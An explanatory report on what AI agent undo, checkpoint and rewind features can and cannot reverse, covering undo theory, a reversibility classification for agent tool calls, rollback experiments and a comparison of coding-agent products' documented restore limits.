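# What users believe AI agent undo and checkpoint features can reverse

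## Undo, checkpoints and AI agents that act in several systems

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor, a command line, an email account or a payment service. The model writes a request, known as a tool call. The tool acts on it and returns a result, which the model processes before writing the next request. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a programmer's editor, can change files, run terminal commands and operate a web browser. Its user either approves its actions or sets rules under which it acts without approval, according to *Safe to Resume?*, a security study of agent recovery by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026).

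One instruction can set off tool calls in systems that belong to different people. Suppose the owner of a small online shop tells her agent, "Correct the price of the blue kettle and tell the customers it affects." The agent edits the price list, a spreadsheet on her laptop, then runs a command that changes the price in the shop's database on a hosting company's server. Finally, it emails the four customers who ordered at the old price. If she then asks the agent software to undo everything, it can restore the spreadsheet if it kept an earlier copy. It can restore the database only if somebody kept a copy of that too and the undo feature can reach it. It can't retrieve the emails, because they are in inboxes that neither she nor her agent can open.

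Reversing an agent's actions seems to be common. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 enterprise survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent action and 42% reported losing revenue to agent failures. They give no breakdown of the reversals, so the 79% may include both restored files and refunded orders.

### Undo inside one program

The problem is much smaller in a single program. A word processor makes every change to the document itself, so it can record the changes and reverse the latest one when the user presses undo. Archer, Conway and Schneider published a model of this in 1984. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, in *Reflections on Undo*, count it among the most influential and trace it through a simple text editor. The model has three lists. The user history records everything the user did, including each press of undo. The active script holds only the commands that produce the current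 document, and the pending script holds the commands that undo has removed and redo could restore.

| Latest action | Active script | Pending script | Text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| type "hi" | type "hi" | empty | hi |
| type "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | empty | hi everybody |
| undo | type "hi" | type "everybody" | hi |
| redo | type "hi", type "everybody" | empty | hi everybody |

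After the undo in the third row, the text is the same as in the first, but the program's user history now has three entries and its pending script is no longer empty. Mancini and colleagues therefore distinguish the state of the document, as if the program had no undo, from the full state of the program, which includes the records that undo needs. Undo restores only the document state.

A short proof from Dix's earlier work shows that it could not restore the full state. The proof assumes that undo always cancels the previous action completely, even when that action was itself an undo. Suppose that, from any given starting state, one command leads to state A and another to state B. Undo from either state returns to the start. A second undo must cancel the first, so it has to return to A if the user came from A, and to B if the user came from B. But the program is in exactly the same state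 in both cases, with no record of the route, so the second undo must have the same result. A and B must therefore be the same state. Since the two commands could be any commands, this kind of undo is possible only in a program with at most two states.

Anyone who builds an undo feature must therefore choose which part of the state it covers. The proof requires leaving out only the program's record of the user's own actions, and it doesn't directly imply anything about email or payments. It does rule out "put everything back" as a specification, if the phrase is taken literally and applied to undo as well.

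Commercial programs left out much more. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) examined two versions of Microsoft Word in *Alas I am Undone*. In Word 5.1, undo worked on the open document but could not reverse saving a file, which they thought unsurprising "to a non-novice". Switching to outline view also disabled undo, although switching to page view did not. Word 6 fixed this inconsistency and let users undo up to 100 commands, but it also introduced a new hazard. Users who had undone too much could recover with redo, but if they made any new edit first, even by accidentally pressing the space bar, the program discarded the redo list and with it up to 100 commands of work.

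According to Mancini and colleagues, experiments on Word 5.1 that Wright, Monk and Harrison reported in 1992 found that even experienced users had great difficulty predicting what undo would do in some contexts. The difficulty came from how Word grouped actions, such as how much typing counted as one step. Users still found the feature useful. The experiments are early evidence that people mispredict undo, but they concern how far back one step goes in one word processor, whereas the question with agents is mostly which systems undo affects.

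*Giving undo attention* (Abowd and Dix, 1992) approaches undo through editors that several people use at the same time, where a colleague may have changed the text between a mistake and the attempt to reverse it. The paper treats undo as a user's intention to recover a past situation, which a system should support, rather than a command that a programmer implements. The user may pursue that intention by any means available, including retyping. The undo command returns the program to an earlier state, which may not be the situation the user had in mind. For the shop owner, the past situation is one in which four customers have not heard about the kettle, and her agent software has no saved state that corresponds to it.

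### Checkpoints, rewind and the recovery boundary

Much agent software offers undo by saving checkpoints, which are copies of selected state, such as files or the conversation with the agent. Rewind and rollback both mean returning that state to what it was at a checkpoint. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, makes a checkpoint at every prompt the user sends. The user can pick a prompt from a rewind menu and choose whether to restore the code, the conversation or both.

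The terms "checkpoint" and "rollback" are older than language models. Researchers in distributed computing developed rollback so that a group of communicating programs could recover from a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides the methods into checkpoint-based ones, which rely solely on saved copies, and log-based ones. Researchers in this field already knew that some things cannot return to an earlier state. A line printer was a standard example, since restoring the program that sent a page does not remove the ink from the paper.

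The recovery boundary separates the state an undo feature can restore from everything it leaves as it is. Wu and colleagues sorted 12 checkpoint systems for agents by the main thing that rollback restores. Some save what the agent framework tracks, such as the conversation, progress through a workflow and remaining steps. Coding agents more often save the project's files. The most extensive systems save the entire virtual machine (a simulated computer) in which the agent works, including its files, memory and running programs.

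Their formal model makes the gap easy to locate. Let *P* be the set of all the components of an agent system, including its conversation record and its files. A checkpoint saves the state of some subset *K* of those components, and *K* is its recovery boundary. Beyond *P* lies the outside world *W*, which contains mailboxes, payment systems, remote databases and the people who use them. A rollback at time *t* then produces a mixture:

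- every component in *K* returns to its saved state;
- every component of *P* outside *K* keeps its current state, restarts from an earlier one or comes back from some other source;
- *W* stays as it is at time *t*.

The last line holds even when *K* covers all of *P*. If the shop owner rolls back both her files and the conversation, the agent loses its record of writing to the customers, but they still have the message, so she may be worse informed than before the rollback.

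An external effect is a consequence outside the recovery boundary, such as a delivered email, a settled payment or a change in another company's database. Even a program that the agent installs on the user's own laptop is external to a checkpoint that covers only the project folder. For external effects, the user is left with what Dix, Finlay and colleagues, in *Human-Computer Interaction*, call forward recovery: accepting the current state and working from there towards the desired one. Their example is a house of cards that collapses when the builder sneezes and has to be built again. Sending a correction email is also forward recovery, but whether it counts as reversing anything is a separate question from what a checkpoint restores.

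Backups and version control also keep earlier copies, but for other purposes. A backup is a copy of data kept apart from the original in case the original is lost or damaged. People usually make backups on a schedule, regardless of who or what has changed the data. A checkpoint follows the agent's work much more closely and may not last long. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's file copies about 30 days after the last one was made.

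Restoring a backup also erases whatever arrived after the copy was made, which the word "restoring" tends to obscure. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server that avoided this loss. It rewound the entire system, let the operator repair the fault, and then replayed the users' recorded actions and the incoming mail on the repaired version. Even though one operator controlled the whole server, replay could still remove messages that someone had already read, for example if the repair was a better spam filter. The software could detect such inconsistencies and compensate for them, but it could not change the fact that the user had read the messages.

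Version control systems such as Git keep a lasting history of a project's files. Programmers decide when to record a version, and they share the history with colleagues. Anthropic describes Claude Code's checkpoints as a tool for quick recovery within a session and advises users to keep using version control for permanent history and collaboration. Cline's checkpoints also use Git, but Cline stores them in a repository separate from the project's own, so one folder may have two Git histories with different contents.

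### How users form a picture of undo

A button marked "rewind" shows very little of this. What a user expects it to do depends on her mental model, her working idea of how the system behaves. In the standard account, *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman separates the designer's conception of a system from the user's. Between them he places the system image: the controls, displays, manuals, help texts and error messages. Users have no access to the designer's conception, so they build their own from the system image. Because people do not always read documentation, most of the explanation has to be in the visible interface.

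Norman's theory suggests that users may misjudge what an agent's undo feature has reversed. When the shop owner rewinds, she sees the spreadsheet return to its old contents and the conversation shorten, which correctly indicate that the feature worked. But the screen may not show her the hosting company's database or the four inboxes, so her mental model could easily omit them or include them among the things that were restored. This is an inference from a theory about the computers of the 1980s. The theory predicts where errors are likely, but does not predict how common they are or which direction they take.

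Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* suggests that people who are unsure what a command erases can become cautious. Norman reports watching people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. All of them had doubts about exactly what each clear key erased. They pressed the key several times before a new problem, and hesitated to press it in the middle of one for fear of losing stored numbers. One woman would not use the calculator's memory at all. These people knew they were unsure, and they gave up useful features as a result. Someone equally unsure about an agent's rewind command might well avoid risky tasks, or make her own copies first.

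### The overestimate as a hypothesis

Do users know where an undo feature's recovery boundary lies, and do mistakes about it change what they delegate to an agent? Users overestimate undo when they believe it can reverse an effect outside that boundary. This belief may lead them to delegate riskier work.

In 1996, Dix, Mancini and Levialdi considered an undo feature that works 99% of the time. They argued that users come to rely on it and try things they would otherwise have avoided, so they make more mistakes, some of which fall within the 1% that undo cannot repair. *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* presents the benefit of the same behaviour, describing undo as a safety net that encourages people to experiment and to try several approaches to a problem. The two views differ over what happens when undo fails. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi held that some errors will occur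 that would never have happened without undo, but allowed that an imperfect undo may still be better overall than none. They argued from examples and did not measure risk-taking.

Agents strengthen the argument in one respect. The textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues includes a principle of commensurate effort, which holds that an action that is hard to undo should also be hard to do. When the shop owner's one-sentence request leads an agent to both email four customers and correct a spreadsheet cell, the emails take her no more effort than the correction, so she can't tell from the act of asking that the emails are permanent.

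Still, the overestimate is a hypothesis, and its two claims need separate evidence. The first is that users of agents believe undo reverses more than it does. Wright and colleagues' experiments and Norman's calculator sessions make it plausible that people are mistaken about undo and clear keys, but neither involved agents, and Norman's users mostly erred towards caution. The second is that this belief changes what people delegate. A user who knows what undo can reverse might still delegate a risky task because it saves her an afternoon, while one who believes that rewind recalls sent email might never give an agent access to her account, for privacy reasons. A test therefore has to measure both what people believe and what they delegate, and show that changing the belief changes what they delegate.

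## What counts as reversing an action

Whether a user overestimates what undo can do depends on what counts as reversing an action. Suppose an agent emails four customers a new price for a kettle, the price turns out to be wrong, and the shop owner writes to them again to correct it. The customers now have the right price, but they still know about the mistake, and one of them may already have cancelled an order. Someone who calls the emails reversible because the owner can send a correction is using a different standard from someone who expects undo to remove them from the customers' inboxes.

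*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, proposes five "Reversibility Classes" for agents' tool calls, based on what recovery from each call would require. The last column below applies these criteria to the shop.

| Class | Name | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Looking up the kettle's price |
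| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, when no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private spreadsheet after saving a copy |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a flight with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing an employee's access to the shop's database |
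| R4 | Irreversible | No action can recall the effect or compensate for it | Emailing the customers |

A call with several effects takes the class of the effect that is hardest to recover from. Under the paper's suggested policy, an agent may make R0 and R1 calls without asking, but should tell the user about R1 calls afterwards. It should ask before each R3 call, and before each R2 call unless the user has approved a budget in advance. It should never make an R4 call without explicit authorisation.

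The classes do not measure harm. Sending an email with a harmless typo is R4, while cancelling a booking can be R2 even if it costs thousands of dollars, provided the owner could have known the amount beforehand. R3 contains actions that need somebody else's help to repair, but Waghmare and Sufi also place all changes to access, passwords and availability there by category, and they list this as a weakness of the scheme.

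### Three requirements for exact restoration

R1 corresponds to exact restoration, and it has three requirements:

- Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the agent acted.
- The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's intervention.
- No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change.

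A record of changes is not enough to reverse an action. A hosting company might log every change to a shop's database, but if only its staff can write old values back, the shop's owner cannot restore anything herself. Even with a copy of the old values and full access, she can't fully reverse a wrong price on her public website once a visitor has ordered at that price.

The same tool call can fall into different classes depending on what happened before it, so users can't judge whether an action is reversible from its type alone. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an edit counted as R1 only if the test software had confirmed a saved copy beforehand. If the software could not save a copy, the edit counted as R4 and the software withheld it. Restoring a saved file also doesn't reverse a payment or message that the same call triggered.

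The requirement about outside parties leaves some cases unclear, because many changes notify people incidentally. Editing a shared document, for example, may trigger an automatic alert. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action as R4 if it is intended to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. When the notification is incidental, they classify the change by whether its state is recoverable. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every possible notification might choose a higher class. The distinction keeps the scheme usable, but a supplier learns as much about a price from an automatic alert as from an email the agent sent on purpose.

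### Rollback that erases later work

Rolling back an agent's edit, like restoring a backup, can erase changes made after the copy was saved. Waghmare and Sufi prepared four variants of a text file that differed only in their characters and line endings. A tool made the agent's edit in each variant, and in some tests a second writer then changed the file.

The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. A whole-file rollback wrote back the saved copy regardless of what had happened since. A guarded rollback did so only if the file had not changed after the agent's edit. A three-way merge used the saved copy together with the later versions to remove the agent's change and keep everything else. All four variants gave the same results:

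| Change after the agent's edit | Whole-file rollback | Guarded rollback | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Edit to a separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| Edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

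Because the variants are nearly identical, the four-out-of-four result shows that the mechanism behaved consistently, but not how often people lose work this way. The tests also ran one change at a time, so they don't cover a colleague typing during the rollback. They do show that a merge can avoid the loss in some cases, and that in others the safest available procedure is to stop and let a person decide.

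The loss is harder to notice in a database. In another test, a tool created a table in SQLite, a database system that keeps its data in an ordinary file, and a later writer added a row to the table. In both trials, deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but also erased the row. Comparing the database before the agent acted with the database after the rollback would have shown no difference. When the researchers added a guard that checked for later changes, it blocked the deletion and the row survived.

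An undo command that counts back from the latest change can also undo the wrong one. In Git, each recorded version of a project is a commit, and a programmer can undo the latest commit by moving the branch back one step. Waghmare and Sufi tried this after a contributor had added a commit on top of the agent's. In both trials, the command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk.

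A safer method makes the reversal conditional. Suppose the agent raised the price of a kettle from $30 to $35. The owner's software could issue the instruction "set the price to $30 if it is still $35" instead of restoring the whole table. In the SQLite tests, a conditional update like this restored the agent's row and kept a later change to a different row. When the later change was to the same row, the update matched no rows, so the newer value stayed. This method needs a record of the old value, which the researchers' test software had to supply because the database tool did not keep one.

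### Restoration that leaves something behind

Rollback can fall short even when nobody else has touched the data. When SQLite numbers a table's rows automatically, it creates a small internal table to hold the counter. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a newly created table of this kind, the empty counter table remained. This rarely matters, but the database is no longer exactly as it was. They class table creation as R2, which permits a limited difference that the user accepts.

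A less obvious exception in the Git tests was a commit made during a merge. A merge combines two lines of work, and Git keeps marker files while one is pending. The agent's tool made a commit at that point, and the researchers undid it with a soft reset, which moves the branch back and leaves the files alone. In both trials, the reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the working files, but not the merge markers. For ordinary commits, the same undo restored everything they measured. The researchers' draft label for the commit tool was R1, and this result shows that the label needs a condition.

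The measurements left out some records, including Git's log of earlier branch positions. Dix's proof about undo implies that no restoration can cover every record of this kind, so even an "exact" restoration is exact only relative to a stated list of what must match.

One SQLite test used a command named ROLLBACK, which cancels the changes in a transaction (a group of database changes that succeed or fail together) as long as the transaction is still open. The agent's tool made each update permanent before it returned, so when the researchers issued ROLLBACK, there was no open transaction to cancel. A programmer who knows the command from her own database work could easily expect it to reverse the updates.

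To see whether closing a browser tab can be reversed, Waghmare and Sufi placed test drafts in several kinds of web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function.

| How the page held the draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, unsaved | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
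| Plain text box, saved after the first edit only | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, unsaved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Loading the page again from its address, instead of restoring the tab, recovered only what the page itself had saved. The comparison shows that closing a tab can be reversed in some cases but not others. Someone who has often recovered drafts by reopening tabs in Firefox is right about those pages, but may still lose a long reply when an agent closes a rich-text editor. The comparison does not show that one browser is better than another, because the researchers automated the browsers differently and ran only two of them without a visible window.

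None of these experiments involved users. They establish that certain expectations would be wrong under certain conditions, but not that anybody holds them.

### Compensation

When the earlier state cannot be restored exactly, a further action may offset the effect. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) formalised this idea in *SAGAS* for database transactions that run for a long time and hold up shorter ones. They proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work can proceed in between. The database system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions amend the part that was completed.

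Suppose a shop owner has $1,000 in her account and asks her agent to book travel to a trade fair. Cancelling a train ticket would bring her balance back to $1,000 because the train company refunds tickets in full. Cancelling a flight would leave her with $940 because the airline deducts $60 from the refund.

| Step | Payment or refund | Balance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | | $1,000 |
| Agent books the flight | −$300 | $700 |
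| Agent books the train | −$80 | $620 |
| Agent finds no hotel room | | $620 |
| Agent cancels the train | +$80 | $700 |
| Agent cancels the flight | +$240 | $940 |

Both bookings are gone, and the account has $60 less than it started with. The flight counts as R2 because the agent could have learned the fee before booking. If the refund had depended on an airline employee's judgement, the flight would have counted as R3.

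In its developer guidance on compensating transactions, Microsoft also uses the example of a trip with booked flights but no hotel room, and cautions that cancelling may not bring a full refund. It recommends offering the customer a different hotel before cancelling anything, and letting the customer decide. A compensating transaction can cost the user money, so starting one automatically can leave them worse off than the problem it was meant to fix.

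An action can also affect other people in ways that reversing it does not undo. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a flight with 100 seats. Customers have reserved 95, and the airline's system has rejected 10 booking requests. One customer reserves the last five seats. A second customer asks for three, and the system rejects her request. The first customer then cancels, which returns the number of reserved seats to 95, but the number of rejections is now 11. If the first customer had never booked, the second would have got her three seats, leaving 98 reserved and 10 rejections.

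Korth and colleagues call compensation "sound" if the final state is the same as if the original transaction had never happened. The airline example fails this test, although they regard the outcome as intuitively acceptable. They also prove that compensation is sound if every operation in the intervening transactions commutes with every compensating operation, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result.

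Addition and subtraction satisfy the condition. Say the shop has 10 kettles in stock, the agent wrongly adds 2 to the count, and a delivery then adds 5, for a total of 17. Subtracting 2 gives 15, the count the shop would have had without the mistake. Restoring the saved count of 10 would have erased the delivery. The airline example fails the condition because the outcome of the second customer's request depended on how many seats were free, and therefore on whether the request came before or after the cancellation.

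Compensation amounts to ordinary undo if nobody has read or used the changed data, but it differs from undo once other people or programs have relied on the change. Korth and colleagues also set aside a group of "real" actions, such as dispensing cash or firing a missile, which no later transaction can compensate for by inverting the state.

The correction email doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories. It compensates in the ordinary sense, because it offsets the first message without erasing it. But Waghmare and Sufi class sending the first message as R4, since nothing removes what the customers have learned. Their R2 also depends on whether the *actor* accepts the remaining difference. The shop owner may think the correction is enough, but a customer who cancelled an order because of the first email may disagree. If a user says that an email is reversible, a researcher would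 have to ask what the user means before counting the answer as a mistake.

### Resuming after a rollback

A rollback may also cause an external effect to happen again. In the model by Wu and colleagues, even a checkpoint of the whole agent system leaves the outside world *W* as it is. Suppose the agent is in state *s* at a checkpoint and then sends the four emails. This takes the agent to a new state *s′* and the world to *W′*:

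(*s*, *W*) → (*s′*, *W′*)

Rolling back to the checkpoint produces the combination (*s*, *W′*), in which the agent has no record of the emails. If it resumes its task from there, it may send all four again.

Sometimes losing the record of an action matters more than repeating the action. An agent may create an item in an outside service and store its ID only in the state that a rollback later discards. The item still exists, but neither the agent nor the user has the ID needed to check or cancel it. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism that ties every kind of external effect to checkpoints in the checkpoint systems they reviewed.

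Conventional software often attaches a unique key to each request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and act only once. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, points out that an agent may generate a slightly different request after a restore, which the outside service then treats as new. The remedy it describes is to record irreversible effects and, after a restore, reuse the recorded result instead of issuing the request again. This works only if the rollback doesn't erase the record.

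If the shop owner thinks rewind has withdrawn the emails, she may tell the agent to carry on, causing it to send a second set. Her mistake could therefore do harm even if it never leads her to delegate a riskier task.

### How many agent tools are irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs. They labelled 333 tools R0, mostly because those tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are R4, 39 are R3, 18 are R2, and the remaining 31 are fully restorable.

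These figures count the tools in a list, not how often agents use each one, so they can't measure what share of agents' actions is irreversible. The labels are also drafts that the authors prepared and audited with AI assistance.

The one review so far gives little assurance. Sufi, a coauthor, assessed a sample of 150 tools. For all but the first nine of the tools he rated, he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. He reached a rating for 148, and 75 of these matched the draft. Of the rest, 67 were higher than the draft label and six were lower. The agreement was very uneven:

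| Draft label | Tools in the sample | Reviewer kept the label |
|---|---:|---:|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 |

The sample included every tool labeled R1, and the reviewer kept that label for only one of them. He moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the disagreements partly to different assumptions about who might observe a change and who can repair it. At least one of the AI system's suggestions was wrong. The two ends of the scale look fairly stable, but the boundary between exact restoration and weaker kinds of recovery was unclear even to an author of the scheme. Ordinary users, who see only a button and its label, probably wouldn't draw it more reliably, though nobody in this study asked them.

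Existing labels on tools would not help them much either. MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or interacting with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools with comparable hints, and the result differed from the registry's label for 118 of them. No combination of hints produced R2, so an agent that relied on them could not tell the owner that a booking can be cancelled for $60.

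Finer classes did not reduce interruptions in tests on recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. Software using these classes would have stopped to ask for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Part of that count comes from the software also treating some web requests as possible disclosures. The recordings contain no user decisions, so the tests could not measure whether people would have approved the right actions.

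### Rollback in agent research

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks and found that only 27, about 6%, offer any rollback mechanism. By comparison, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. None of the works from before 2025 had a rollback mechanism, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026.

The 27 works cover three operations. Rollback of internal state corrects something the agent has stored, such as a wrong kettle price in its memory. Workflow rollback compensates for a task that stopped halfway, as when the agent cancels the flight and train after failing to find a hotel. Rollback of external effects tries to undo a completed payment or deletion in another system. Ding and colleagues did not count the three separately, but they judge rollback of external effects to be the rarest. They also found that none of the works reports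 how often recovery succeeds after stored state has gone wrong, or what resources it takes.

The exact figure is uncertain, because two coders who checked part of the collection agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either of them had marked as offering rollback. Ding and colleagues argue that the contrast with retrieval would hold even if the true number were several times higher, which seems right given the size of the gap. However, their collection consists mainly of research papers, and rewind features are more common in products, especially coding agents, than this count suggests.

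## What agent checkpoints and rewind commands restore

Companies that make coding agents document what their undo features restore, and much of this documentation is specific about files. It describes how the companies intend the features to work, so independent tests could find that they behave differently.

Anthropic lists at length the changes that Claude Code's rewind command doesn't restore. Whether the command restores a file depends mostly on which tool the agent used to change it, and a user watching the agent work has little reason to keep track of that.

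### How Claude Code's rewind works

Claude Code builds its checkpoints, one for each prompt, from copies of individual files. Anthropic describes a process with three steps:

1. Before the agent changes a file with one of its editing tools, Claude Code saves a copy of the file.
2. To go back, the user types `/rewind`, or presses Escape twice while the input box is empty, then picks an earlier prompt and what to restore.
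3. Claude Code returns the files it modified to their contents at the checkpoint and deletes the files it has created since. If she chose to restore the conversation, it also puts her original prompt back in the input box, so that she can change it and send it again.

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop sends two prompts. After the first, the agent edits her price list. After the second, it edits the price list again and creates a trade discount page. If she rewinds the code to the second prompt, the discount page disappears and the price list returns to its state after the first prompt.

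The menu includes an option to restore code only if Claude Code has captured file edits since the chosen prompt. If the agent has only run commands, the option is missing, which might alert an attentive user. If the agent has used both editing tools and commands, the option appears but may undo only part of the agent's work.

Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. When it discards an older checkpoint, it deletes the copies that no remaining checkpoint needs, apart from the first copy of each file. Users can still rewind after closing the program if they resume the session. The copies last about 30 days by default, and users can set a longer period. Once the copies are gone, a rewind can fail with a message that it restored no files.

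### What Claude Code's rewind misses

Anthropic lists four gaps, most of them with exceptions:

- Files changed by shell commands, the text instructions that an agent gives to the operating system. Deleting, moving or rewriting a file this way leaves nothing for rewind to restore.
- Most edits by subagents, which are further agents that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. Rewind usually misses these edits even when the subagent uses the ordinary editing tools. It does cover some packaged instructions, called skills, that run in the foreground during the user's own turn.
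- Most edits from outside the session, including those the user makes by hand and those from another Claude Code session running at the same time.
- Linked files. A link gives a file an additional name or location, so that a settings file stored elsewhere can appear inside the project folder. Some package managers, which install code written by others, also rely on links.

Claude Code shows a warning with the number of linked files it skipped. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar warning for files changed by commands.

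The gap for shell commands has an exception that makes the results harder to predict. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other programs on the same agent, that rewind can reverse a command's effect on a file if an editing tool had already modified that file in the main conversation. Suppose the agent has edited the shop's price list but not its catalogue, then runs a command that changes $30 to $35 in both. A rewind returns the price list to $30 but leaves the catalogue at $35, so two files that matched before and after the command no longer match. If the owner checks only the price list, she will probably conclude that the rewind worked.

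Similarly, Claude Code normally does not capture edits made by hand, but it may do so if the session has also changed the same file. A rewind could therefore remove a paragraph that the user wrote herself.

### Five other products

The table below compares Claude Code with Cursor and VS Code, two code editors with built-in agents; Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent; Replit, an online service for building and hosting apps; and IBM Bob, a coding assistant. It is based on Cursor's agent documentation, Google's *Rewind* and *Checkpointing*, Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* and IBM's *Rollback*. "No" means that the company either explicitly says the feature doesn't cover the effect or limits the feature to something else.

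| Product and command | Files edited by tool | Files changed by command | Conversation | Database | External services | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/rewind` | Yes, except linked files and most subagent edits | No, unless an editing tool had already changed the file | User chooses | No | No | Latest 100 checkpoints; about 30 days by default |
| Cursor, Restore Checkpoint | Yes | Not stated | Stays as it is | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
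| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Yes | No | User chooses | No | No | Not stated |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Yes | Yes, if the change followed a snapshot | Restored | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| VS Code, Restore Checkpoint | Yes | No | Later turns removed | No | No | Not stated |
| Replit, Rollback | Yes | Yes | Restored | Development only | Not stated | Not stated |
| IBM Bob, rollback | Yes, except excluded file types | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated | Until the user deletes the task's conversation |

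The two "yes" entries for commands are inferences. Google and Replit both describe snapshots of all project files, and a snapshot like that should restore a file no matter what changed it.

Gemini CLI has two undo commands that differ in what they can recover. `/rewind` reverses changes made by the agent's editing tools. `/restore` uses a copy of the whole project, which the program saves when the user approves a tool that modifies files. If the agent edits a file and then deletes a folder by command, `/restore` should recover both the file and the folder, because the copy predates both changes. If the deletion comes first, there may be no copy to restore. `/restore` is off by default, so users who haven't turned it on in the settings file have only `/rewind`.

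Some other agents do save copies when they run commands. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, Cline takes a snapshot of the project files every time it modifies a file or runs a command. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, takes one before it runs any of a list of destructive commands, including those that delete, move or overwrite files. Commands don't trigger checkpoints in Tabnine's coding agent. It makes checkpoints while it waits for the user's approval, so it makes none when the user has switched off approvals.

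Cline suggests that users rely on its checkpoints and let the agent move fast instead of checking each change. It claims that the cost of a mistake then "drops to nearly zero". The vendor's claim can hold only for mistakes in the project's files. An agent working quickly in a customer database or email account can make serious mistakes that file snapshots don't cover.

Restoring a whole project has a disadvantage too, because it can overwrite the user's own work. GitHub contradicts itself about whether this happens in Copilot CLI, a similar command-line agent. In the main text of its documentation, it says that rewinding restores only the files that Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. In a warning on the same page, it says that rewinding returns the entire workspace to its earlier state, undoing manual edits and changes from shell commands, and deletes every file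 created since the snapshot.

Suppose the shop owner has written a new delivery policy in the project folder since her last prompt. According to the main text of GitHub's page, she would keep the policy after a rewind, but according to the warning, she would lose it. She can't tell from the page which to expect, and a researcher would have to test the program to mark her answer right or wrong.

GitHub Copilot CLI does not back up files over 10 MB, and if more than 500 files change in one turn, it backs up none of that turn's file changes, so a large accidental change may be harder to reverse than a small one.

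IBM Bob's snapshots leave out images, videos, archives, logs, database files, any files that the project's Git settings exclude, and `.env` files, in which programmers commonly keep passwords and other settings. According to an earlier version of IBM's documentation, *Checkpoints*, Bob did not automatically make a checkpoint before running a command, and users could choose whether to remove the later conversation along with the file changes.

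### External effects and missing buttons

Microsoft is the most explicit about external effects. It warns that a VS Code checkpoint does not reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes that tools made to external services. For those, it refers users to Git and the service's own recovery controls. Replit only advises users to consider the impact on external integrations before rolling back. Docker's *Snapshots* says that its agent's snapshots cover only files on disk, so readers have to infer that restoring one will not unsend an email.

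Tools differ in how they handle conversation history. Cursor restores files and keeps all the messages, while VS Code restores files and removes the later turns. Kiro's *Rewind* describes a command that starts a new branch of the conversation from an earlier point and leaves every file as it is.

Deleting a conversation can also delete its checkpoints. IBM suggests deleting old task conversations to free memory, which also removes their snapshots. According to an answer in *Checkpoint storage question*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Cursor's checkpoints survive a restart but are deleted along with their chat. An older Cursor documentation page says the program also cleans up checkpoints automatically, but doesn't state how long they are kept. Tabnine clears them when a new session starts.

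Sometimes the restore button is missing. According to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor deliberately omits it from sessions that run in the cloud or in the background. In *Revert/Restore Checkpoint Button Missing*, several users reported that the button had vanished, one of them in a version from August 2026. A reply recommended using the editor's separate local history to recover work and saving to Git before long agent sessions. These are individual reports, so they do not show how often the problem occurs.

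Users may also have to learn new limits when a product changes. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer plans on June 18, 2026, although enterprise customers and holders of paid access keys can still use it. Google directs everyone else to Antigravity CLI. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced the change in *An important update* and acknowledged that Antigravity CLI would not match every Gemini CLI feature at first. They did not name checkpoints or rewind among the features they promised to keep.

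### Replit's split between development and production

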